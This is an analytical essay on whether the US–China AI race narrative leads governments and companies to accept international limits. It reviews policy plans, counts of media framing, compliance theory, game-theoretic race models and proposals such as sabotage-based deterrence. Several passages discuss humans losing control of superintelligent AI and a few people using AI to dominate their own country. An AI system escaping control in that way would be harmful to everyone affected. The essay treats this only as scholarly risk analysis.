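# The AI race as a national imperative, and whether it leads governments and companies to accept international rules

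## What the race claim says, and what counts as compliance

The national-imperative narrative is the claim that a country's safety, wealth or standing requires it to be ahead of a named rival in artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, the rival is usually China. Politicians and companies make race appeals when they use this claim to argue for or against a particular policy, such as more public money for AI, tighter export controls or fewer rules at home. The claim matters for international governance because, under any agreement to restrain AI, governments and companies would have to accept limits while believing that someone else is trying to get ahead of them. These limits are rules, treaty duties or pledges that restrict what they may build, test, sell or deploy.

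A plain example opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July of that year. Its first sentence puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The country with the largest "AI ecosystem", it continues, will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and America and its allies must win this race as America won the space race. Four claims make up the argument, and each could be true or false whatever the truth of the others:

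- There is a race.
- The race has a finish, or a prize that lasts. The space race had a finish, since somebody had to land on the Moon first. AI has no obvious Moon. The prize on offer is the power to set standards, and the official web summary of *America's AI Action Plan* adds the hope of turning today's lead into "an enduring global alliance".
- The rival is running. The introduction mentions only "competitors", but later headings name China, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the whole document as a plan for a race with China.
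- Limits cost speed. To keep the lead, American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", and federal agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they decide where to send AI money.

The claim that limits slow a country down is about domestic rules, which slow only one of the two countries. A treaty that slowed both equally would leave their relative positions unchanged. A politician who uses the claim against a treaty must also assume that the rival would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. The White House accepts some limits. The plan leaves room for "prudent" state laws, includes a commitment to watch for unforeseen risks from AI, and calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, which limit the rival.

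### From 2017 to 2026

Eight years earlier, in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build a first-mover advantage. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The State Council admitted that China still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In the same plan, it scheduled a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and security assessments for 2025.

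The Chinese plan lacked the rival that the full narrative includes. The legal scholar Boine points out in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the plan never mentioned the United States and that it appeared when many countries were publishing AI strategies; Canada had gone first, in March 2017, also with the aim of global leadership. It was American commentators who presented the two countries as rivals. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, described the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over the best human players of the board game Go as China's "Sputnik moment". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the phrase "AI Cold War" to an October 2018 article in the magazine *Wired*, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All".

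By March 2021 the claim had official standing in Washington. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up in 2018, delivered its final report under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work. Its covering letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, said that America "must win the AI competition" with China. Yet the chapter summarised in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* also recommended a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on AI and other new technologies, and said the United States could compete without ending collaborative research. The commission rejected the comparison with the space race that the White House later embraced, observing that the United States and China were not in parallel lanes as the Americans and Soviets had been.

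In early 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was released and performed on par with some leading American models. This renewed the alarm, and company heads told Congress that America had to win. The Action Plan followed within months. By June 2026 the idea had spread so far that Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, brought together diplomats, economists, a former Japanese foreign minister and others to dispute the view that AI is a zero-sum contest between two powers.

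### Military, economic, ideological and "sovereign" versions

People who agree that there is a race often disagree about what it is for. In the military version, the goal is advantage in war. He and Heeks cite the US Defense Department's 2023 aim of "decisive superiority on the battlefield" and the Chinese army's turn toward what it calls "intelligentized warfare". The economic version is about industries and markets. China's State Council, for example, wanted the country's core AI industry to exceed one trillion yuan by 2030. Schmidt and Work added an ideological version when they called the contest "a values competition" and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

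Outside the United States and China, the claim often takes the form of "sovereign AI", the idea that a country needs its own chips, data centres and models to avoid depending on anyone else's. South Korea's presidential adviser on AI promoted this as a strategy for countries wary of both American and Chinese dominance. Some in the Korean industry objected that a state-backed national language model would draw money away from useful applications and favour domestic giants, including the adviser's former employer.

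Different versions of the race claim probably make different limits hard to accept. A government that cares mainly about markets can give up a class of weapon without much harm to its aims. Leaders who object to the rival's political system itself distrust almost any bargain with it. A country pursuing sovereign AI has reason to resist rules that lock in the front-runners' advantage, even if it fears no particular enemy.

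### Counting the rhetoric

The best count of race language is in *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The researchers searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found that 125,567 mentioned AI. They then looked for four "frames", or standard ways of presenting AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush, and as the end of work.

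| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames. But more than 95 percent of the AI articles used none of them, and competition's share of AI coverage had peaked in 2015. The count is also a poor measure of talk about rival states. The search picked up any article in which "AI" appeared within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "competition", so an article about two software companies competing for customers would count. PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, was the largest source of the competition frame, with 380 of the 1,702 occurrences. AI companies made up 36 percent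 of the organisations mentioned in those articles, and foreign governments made up 1.4 percent.

An earlier CSET study covered only about 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, but it is more useful on motive because it sorted each use of the competition frame by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to press for a change of policy, or criticised the frame itself. In the United States, those who used it to press for change came mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

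Governments choose such language with care. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, read 22 European strategies and observed three drafting committees over six months. They found that drafters deliberately set fear beside hope to create urgency, but they state that they did not trace any effect on what readers then did. Stone (2026) complains in *Narrative Frames* that studies of political metaphor define their terms and methods inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare. The research therefore establishes that race talk is common and often purposeful, but not that it changes policy.

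### What there is to accept

International AI governance is a loose collection of instruments, few of them legally binding. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in 2024, was the first legally binding international treaty on AI and concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and it affects foreign companies because they want access to the European market. He and Heeks report that European firms, large American technology companies and the US government have pressed the EU to soften or pause parts of the Act.

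Other texts have no legal force. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics, the African Union has a continental strategy, Latin American states have the Montevideo Declaration, and governments issue joint declarations at AI summits. Companies publish their own safety policies, which they can rewrite. None of these instruments caps how capable a model may become, and no treaty between the United States and China restricts what either may build. A government can therefore accept a good deal of AI governance without giving up anything that matters in a race.

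### Acceptance, compliance and depth

Acceptance means signing, ratifying, legislating or publicly pledging a limit. Compliance means behaving as an accepted limit requires, for whatever reason. A good record of compliance may not prove that rules work, for reasons scholars of international relations have debated for three decades.

Optimists start from *On Compliance*, in which Chayes and Chayes (1993) proposed that states have a general propensity to keep their agreements. They argued that officials follow established rules by default because they lack the time to reweigh the pros and cons every day, and that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests. When states do fall short, the usual causes, in their view, are vague wording, lack of means or changed circumstances, and consultation and technical help work better than punishment. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that the propensity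 to comply is an assumption nobody can verify by counting, because it is unclear how to score Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also gave an example of compliance that achieved nothing, in which members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

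Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but denied that this was good news. They imagined a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, counts the wrong notes at concerts, and finds no more than in a rival district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and mostly avoid those they would fail to comply with. The board member did not measure how difficult the music was. Downs and colleagues called the equivalent for treaties depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

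Their model shows why deep treaties need more enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. A country that cheats gains *g* for one period, then loses *l* in each of the *n* periods in which its partner retaliates. If losses one period ahead count for a fraction *d* of losses today, cheating does not pay as long as

*g* ≤ *l*(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ).

As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so retaliation has to last longer (a higher *n*). With *d* at 0.95, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

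The arms treaties that Downs and colleagues examined mostly fit their argument. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number that the two sides already had or were building. Its successor would have let their nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which capped the size of warships, was ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, although the ceiling was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The deep missile cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they had little enforcement behind them. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say what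 it would have built otherwise. That is a fair point, but it makes their argument depend heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty.

It is even harder to guess what would have happened without an agreement when the subject is AI. Downs and colleagues suggested two rough baselines, conduct at the time of signing or the trend before it. In most fields the two give similar answers. But because AI capabilities are rising so fast, an agreement to train no model more capable than today's best would be extremely deep measured against the trend, even though it would require no change from conduct at signing. The trend is the better guide here. If a company already tests its models before release and meant to continue, a pledge to do so is a limit it has accepted and complies with, but the pledge has no depth because it doesn't change what the company does.

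Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the same suspicion statistically. Earlier research had found that governments which accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, a promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade, tended to keep it. Von Stein corrected for the conditions that had led them to sign and found that the commitment had little effect of its own. It mostly screened for states that were already inclined to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not rule out a real effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the data, and argued that selection accounted for little of the gap between the rival results. Their first point is right, but a signature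 followed by good behaviour is weak evidence of restraint until someone has shown what the signatory would otherwise have done.

### Separating the story from the rivalry

It is similarly hard to tell whether race appeals cause governments to reject limits. If a government rejects a limit and its leaders blame a rival, the rival may really have been close behind, and any government would have refused. The leaders may have sincerely overestimated the rival. Or they may have had other reasons, such as protecting the profits of companies that lobby against regulation, and used the rival as a respectable excuse.

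Boine argues that the story of a race does much to drive the race itself. In her account, once Americans saw a cold war, export controls came to feel necessary and cooperation on safety naive, and the controls then pushed China to race harder. This sequence is plausible, but one would see the same thing if China's growing ability had caused both the talk and the controls. In a review of major policy documents and 62 academic publications, He and Heeks found support for each reading. Many authors thought that Americans had exaggerated the threat; a 2024 source listed 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China. Others granted that some of the fear rested on genuine security concerns. A claim that China was close behind could be an exaggeration in one year and accurate a few years later, so each such claim needs to be checked against the facts at the time it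 was made.

Comparison helps more than close reading of speeches. The NSCAI and the 2025 White House both wanted America to beat China, and only the NSCAI made a standing dialogue with Beijing part of its strategy, so belief in a race does not settle policy by itself. Cases in which the rival turned out not to be running are especially informative, because actual rivalry cannot explain a refusal there. Cases with no rival at all show how often states turn down limits for other reasons. For any case, five questions keep these possibilities apart:

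1. What did the speakers claim about the rival, and was it true at the time?
2. What limit was on offer, and how deep was it?
3. Did the government or company accept it?
4. Did it then keep the limit, and could anyone check? Checking of this kind is called verification, and without it a record of compliance may only be a record of undetected cheating.
5. What else could explain the result, such as cost, company interests, a change of government or a limit too shallow to be worth refusing?

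## How race appeals could help or hinder agreement

Some scholars expect race appeals to wreck agreements on AI, while others doubt that governments would accept any agreement without such appeals. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a disaster is, what the winner would gain, what the loser would suffer and how much each side trusts the other. A small game with invented numbers shows how these factors interact and which of them a race appeal can change.

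### A game with a shared catastrophe

Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race in AI or restrain themselves. If only one races, it gains 10 points and its rival gains nothing. If both race, each gains 7. If both restrain themselves, each gains only 6 because the benefits of AI arrive later. If at least one state races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that takes 40 points from each state, including one that held back. Any racing therefore lowers each state's average score by 40*p*.

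| Outcome for one state | Points | At *p* = 5% | At *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 − 40*p* | 8 | 4 |
| Both race | 7 − 40*p* | 5 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | −40*p* | −2 | −6 |

At a 5 percent risk, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of −2 if the rival races. So both race and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

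At a risk of 15 percent, racing alone brings 4 and mutual restraint brings 6, so a state that expects restraint does best to restrain too. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because a state that restrains while its rival races gets −6 instead of 1. Suppose a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability *q*. Restraint then brings 6*q* − 6(1 − *q*) on average, and racing brings 4*q* + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better only if *q* is above 7/9, or 78 percent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. The game changes at a risk of 10 percent, where racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same.

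A race appeal can change what its listeners believe each of these numbers to be. Suppose the risk is 15 percent and leaders become convinced that second place means subjugation, which makes being left behind 10 points worse. They then need to be 89 percent sure (17/19) that the rival will hold back before they do so themselves. If instead they think the lone winner's prize is 14 rather than 10, racing alone beats mutual restraint by 8 to 6, and no amount of trust is enough. Claiming that the rival is already racing lowers *q* directly. These beliefs can have their effect even if they are false. Leaders can also encourage restraint by warning that the rival's recklessness could kill everyone. If the warning raises the perceived risk to 25 percent, the trust required falls to 54 percent.

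### What checking and penalties change

Verification gives each side better grounds for trust. If it exposes cheating early enough, the other side can also start racing before it has lost, so both sides race instead of one. At a 5 percent risk, a cheat gets 8 if unnoticed and 5 if caught early. Once the chance of early detection passes two thirds, cheating brings less on average than the 6 from keeping the agreement. At a 15 percent risk, even a one-in-two chance of early detection lowers the trust required from 78 to 50 percent, because a cheat gains less and a side that trusts a cheat loses less.

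Penalties change the payoffs directly. At a 5 percent risk, an expected penalty of more than 2 points removes the gain from cheating on a partner that restrains itself. The expected penalty must exceed 7 points to make restraint the best choice even against a rival that races. In a game with only two states, the rival must be willing and able to impose the penalty, because there is no one else to do it.

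The game leaves out a great deal. Real states choose repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. They can also slow down without stopping. Companies and third countries make choices too, and nobody can measure *p*. In the game, two racers are also no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 15 percent to more than 32.5 percent, restraining alone would be better than racing too, and restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

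Nor are rivals usually equal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a leader and a laggard competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of the system; if it paused to make the system safe, there is none. They measure the cost of losing control against the benefit of a safe win, and find four possible "worlds":

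- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, both would prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

In their model, a lead makes the leading state more willing to pause and its rival less willing. Under the settings they label "informed enemies", the winner takes everything and the stronger state usually wins. Two equal states can then sustain a joint pause if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but neither would pause while the other raced unless that ratio reached about 8.9. If one state has a lead that would win it 88 percent of contests in which both behaved alike, it will join a pause however small the harm from losing control, while the trailing state will join only if the ratio is at least about 3.6.

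Roussel and colleagues add that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the new AI safety institutes. That is thin evidence, because setting up an institute to study models does not show that a government would pause. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

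### The security dilemma

Fear drives much of the behaviour in these games, and political scientists had a theory of it long before modern AI. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened other states whatever the British intended. When other states arm in response, the first state feels less safe and has reason to arm again. Similarly, a government that builds data centres purely out of fear may look to a rival across the Pacific just like one that wants to dominate.

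Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly. In the stag hunt, which gives the trust game its name, the hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one chases a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter who will starve unless he eats that day may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. People who claim that second place in AI would be fatal are telling a country that it is in the starving hunter's position, where it may break an agreement even if it wants one and trusts the other side.

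The way officials describe a choice can also settle it in advance. In a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. A politician who considers only an American or a Chinese victory in AI makes the same omission.

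### Why knowing more can raise the risk

An early formal model of an AI race gives a reason for caution about the idea, which the security dilemma might suggest, that rivals should simply learn more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

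Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win at the same safety level. Against this, it adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

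or at full safety if that fraction is more than 1. With *μ* = 1, two teams that hate each other completely run a 50 percent risk of disaster, and five such teams run an 80 percent risk. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the risk disappears. Race appeals bear on *e*, since they teach each side to regard the other's success as a calamity.

The risk depends on what teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both. A team that doesn't know its own capability sets its precautions by its average chance of winning, while one that knows it is weak has reason to take fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts its safety level to Δ/*e*, where Δ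 is its lead, so it takes almost no precautions in a close race. However, Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own.

Inspectors under a treaty would check whether a rival was keeping the rules, which builds trust. They might also learn how advanced the rival's AI was, which in this model makes racing more dangerous. The model doesn't include a treaty, so it can't be used to compare the two effects.

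In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. A faster and more open race might therefore be steadier. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners, and that they already do. Kreps has a point about miscalculation, but the case for a faster race also depends on openness, and a state that thinks victory will be decisive has a strong reason to hide its best work.

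### Selling one deal to two audiences

The discussion so far has treated each state as a single decision-maker. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, interest groups and ministries at the other. Leaders in both countries need a deal that is acceptable at both tables.

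Putnam starts with an economic summit held in Bonn in 1978. Germany promised extra public spending or tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts towards 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices. The governments kept virtually all of these pledges. Putnam judges that without the agreement they would very probably not have made such large changes when they did, so the deal had depth in the sense used earlier. But it was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed". American officials sometimes invited foreign negotiators to press Washington harder.

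Bonn was a bargain among allies, so it is an optimistic comparison for rivals. It still suggests looking for the effect of race appeals in arguments within each government. Officials who want limits on AI have to persuade their colleagues, and a rival's demand for the same limit may discredit them where an ally's would have helped. But these officials can also use the race appeal themselves, by presenting the limit as a way to hold the rival back. Five schools of thought differ on which of these effects to expect and on whether limits could hold.

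### Race talk that fulfils itself

If each side restrains only when it trusts the other, talk of a race can bring one about. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States may goad China into a contest that China has not joined. They see three risks in such a contest:

1. The United States might lose.
2. The race might start a war. It would tempt governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and it would leave them unsure who was stronger. Nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win.
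3. Humans might lose control of AI altogether. Unlike the first two risks, this one has no precedent in earlier arms races.

Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who, like Boine, traced the story of a race to the American side. The US government doesn't always act as if it is in a race either. It has loosened export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions.

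A year earlier, in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) listed other signs that no race to AGI was under way: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many leading models. They took the premise that racing reduces safety from earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. They propose that when one state races, its rival concludes that joint restraint is hopeless and races too.

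This can happen only if the real situation resembles the game at 15 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma the rival races anyway, so the talk does no extra harm. Even in a trust game, talk changes the outcome only if it moves the rival's confidence across the threshold. If China's leaders give American restraint a 30 percent chance, they have already decided. They can also watch American budgets, chip controls and data centres, so reassuring words may count for little unless those change too. The argument is most persuasive for the period before either government has committed serious resources, when a rival's intentions are still open and there is little else to judge them by.

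### Racing that defeats its own aim

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept nearly everything that advocates of racing believe, including that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that a nuclear-armed rival watching such a project near completion would have reason to attack before it succeeded, unless the rival could steal the results, in which case the leader would gain no lasting lead.

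A state that avoided war would still have to control its AI. AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities advanced very fast, and that speed would leave its makers the least time to learn to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and that verification need not be perfect. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. With those numbers, a state should restrain itself if it sees even an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. The game at the start of this section required a 78 percent chance. The difference comes entirely from the payoffs, which are invented in both cases. Katzke and Futerman also concede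 that a state could rationally build superintelligence despite the danger to humanity. A government concerned with survival would go ahead if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build one, with equally bad results.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because a race is dangerous. They also lower racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, since rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or catch up soon after. With these payoffs, a country does no better by racing than by restraining itself if its rival holds back, but it does better by racing if its rival races, so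 any doubt about the rival favours racing. They ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, but that order is enough to produce this result. They suggest deterrence, verification and penalties to change the result, but admit that few concrete proposals for strong enforcement exist.

This position is hard to rebut when a government is pursuing superintelligence for military supremacy, but most race appeals have lesser aims. In its 2025 plan, the White House cited standards, markets and military benefits. A president who wants those can believe in the race without believing in either decisive advantage or loss of control. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The argument gives leaders who put *p* near zero no reason to change course.

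Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about checking compliance. They draw on a theory by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which holds that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology is not widely used across the economy. Inspections can then reveal cheating without exposing other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous and visible data centres. But Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. Vaynman and Volpe have the better case for now, because the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also sell it to the public. A large data centre full of AI chips could therefore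 belong to a weapons project or an office-software business.

### Bargaining from a lead

A country may have to win the AI race, or nearly win it, before it can get a good agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), he proposed that the United States offer China a deal once American victory was clear. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He also argued that a country far enough ahead could use some of its lead time to work on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also hoped that democracies could turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage.

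The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, but can take full precautions only if the lead is large enough. A country can therefore sincerely want both a lead and limits, and race appeals made for this reason are not simply excuses for avoiding rules.

The country that is behind may refuse a deal. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not strike before the lead became decisive, and would then either give in or be defeated with bearable losses. In the leader-and-laggard model, the laggard was the one that refused to pause. China would also have to believe that a dominant United States would keep its promises. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a promise of non-interference is very weak when no one can resist the state that makes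 it. The winner would have to want the deal too, and Rendall and colleagues see little concern for controlling superintelligence in the Trump administration's pursuit of dominance. A government that has told its voters for years that winning matters above all else may find it hard to explain why it is stopping to negotiate.

### Restraint by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher approach in 2025, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, which wanted America to win the competition, but this proposal would stop anyone from winning. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, no state completes a superintelligence project because its rivals would wreck it first. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every major power knows this, none has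 much reason to start such a project. The threat supplies the penalty that the game needed without requiring states to ratify a treaty.

It would also depend on race beliefs, because the threat is credible only if leaders think that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable. An official who isn't worried about a rival gaining a decisive advantage won't risk a war over a data centre. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also stresses that stability will depend on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

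Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support further study of this kind of deterrence but doubt that it could last. Better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the computing power needed, and eventually a project might not require a large, detectable data centre. As companies improved their defences, quiet sabotage would fail more often, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A state could also bomb a building in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a forbidden model there. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over apparently harmless activity, though they think it more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

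The threat of sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement because it is doubtful now and will be dangerous later, but it might still push governments towards one. Inspections look more attractive when the alternative is living under that threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value deterrence mainly because it might allow more time.

### National interest as the language of ratification

Supporters of limits on AI may have to appeal to rivalry with China to get a treaty through the United States Senate. Approval takes a two-thirds vote, and senators who distrust China might vote for a treaty they think restrains it, but not for one justified only by its benefit to humanity. In this view, if advocates refuse to appeal to the AI race, only opponents of any limit will be making arguments that could persuade these senators.

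Who seeks approval for an agreement also matters. According to an old idea, only a hawk like President Richard Nixon could have made peace with China, since nobody could call him soft. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) finds partial support for this. A hard line can make it easier to get arms control ratified, but doves can get around the problem, for example by striking deals with other members of the political elite.

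In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe make the related argument that the arms race could push leading states and companies to form a kind of cartel, which would enforce standards such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware for military AI. Companies might join to win better-paid government contracts and avoid losing access to rich markets. This argument relies on self-interest, whereas Katzke and Futerman's relies on a sense of common danger. The standards would make military AI easier to recognise but would not by themselves stop anyone from building it. The cartel might also burden newcomers more than its own members.

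The main problem with presenting limits on AI as a national victory is that a president who tells the Senate a treaty locks in America's lead is also heard in Beijing. An argument that widens support at one of Putnam's two tables, the domestic and the international, can narrow it at the other. Presenting limits this way could also encourage shallow agreements that each side announces as a triumph. Officials who win votes by describing a rival as a permanent threat also give later leaders an argument for leaving the treaty. Agreement is still possible if both governments can justify the treaty at home in different but compatible ways. One might say that it had preserved its lead, and the other that it had won recognition as an equal.

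### Telling the positions apart

These positions overlap, and more than one could be right about the same case. They often differ on the order of events, such as whether a rival sped up before or after the race talk began, or whether a treaty came when one side was ahead or when the two were level. Race talk may also matter little compared with costs, company interests and the rival's actual strength.

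| If this is right | The cases should show | This would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Race talk fulfils itself | Rivals that were idle or undecided speed up after hearing it, and governments refuse limits out of exaggerated fear | The rival had committed itself before the talk began, or ignored it |
| Racing defeats its own aim | Bitter rivals accept limits once their leaders see the danger as shared, even with imperfect checking | Leaders who plainly understand the danger keep racing |
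| A lead gives bargaining power | Agreements come while one side is clearly ahead, and largely on its terms | The side that is behind refuses until it has caught up |
| Threats of sabotage enforce restraint | States hold back from projects that rivals could find and wreck | States hide or scatter their projects, or attack each other |
| National interest wins ratification | Leaders get deep limits approved by presenting them as gains over a rival, and the limits last | Leaders use race appeals mainly to defeat limits, or the limits sold this way are shallow |
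| Race talk matters little | Acceptance follows cost, verification and the rival's real strength, however loud the talk | Governments facing similar costs and rivals choose differently after different appeals |

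## Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1961: race appeals that defeated restraint

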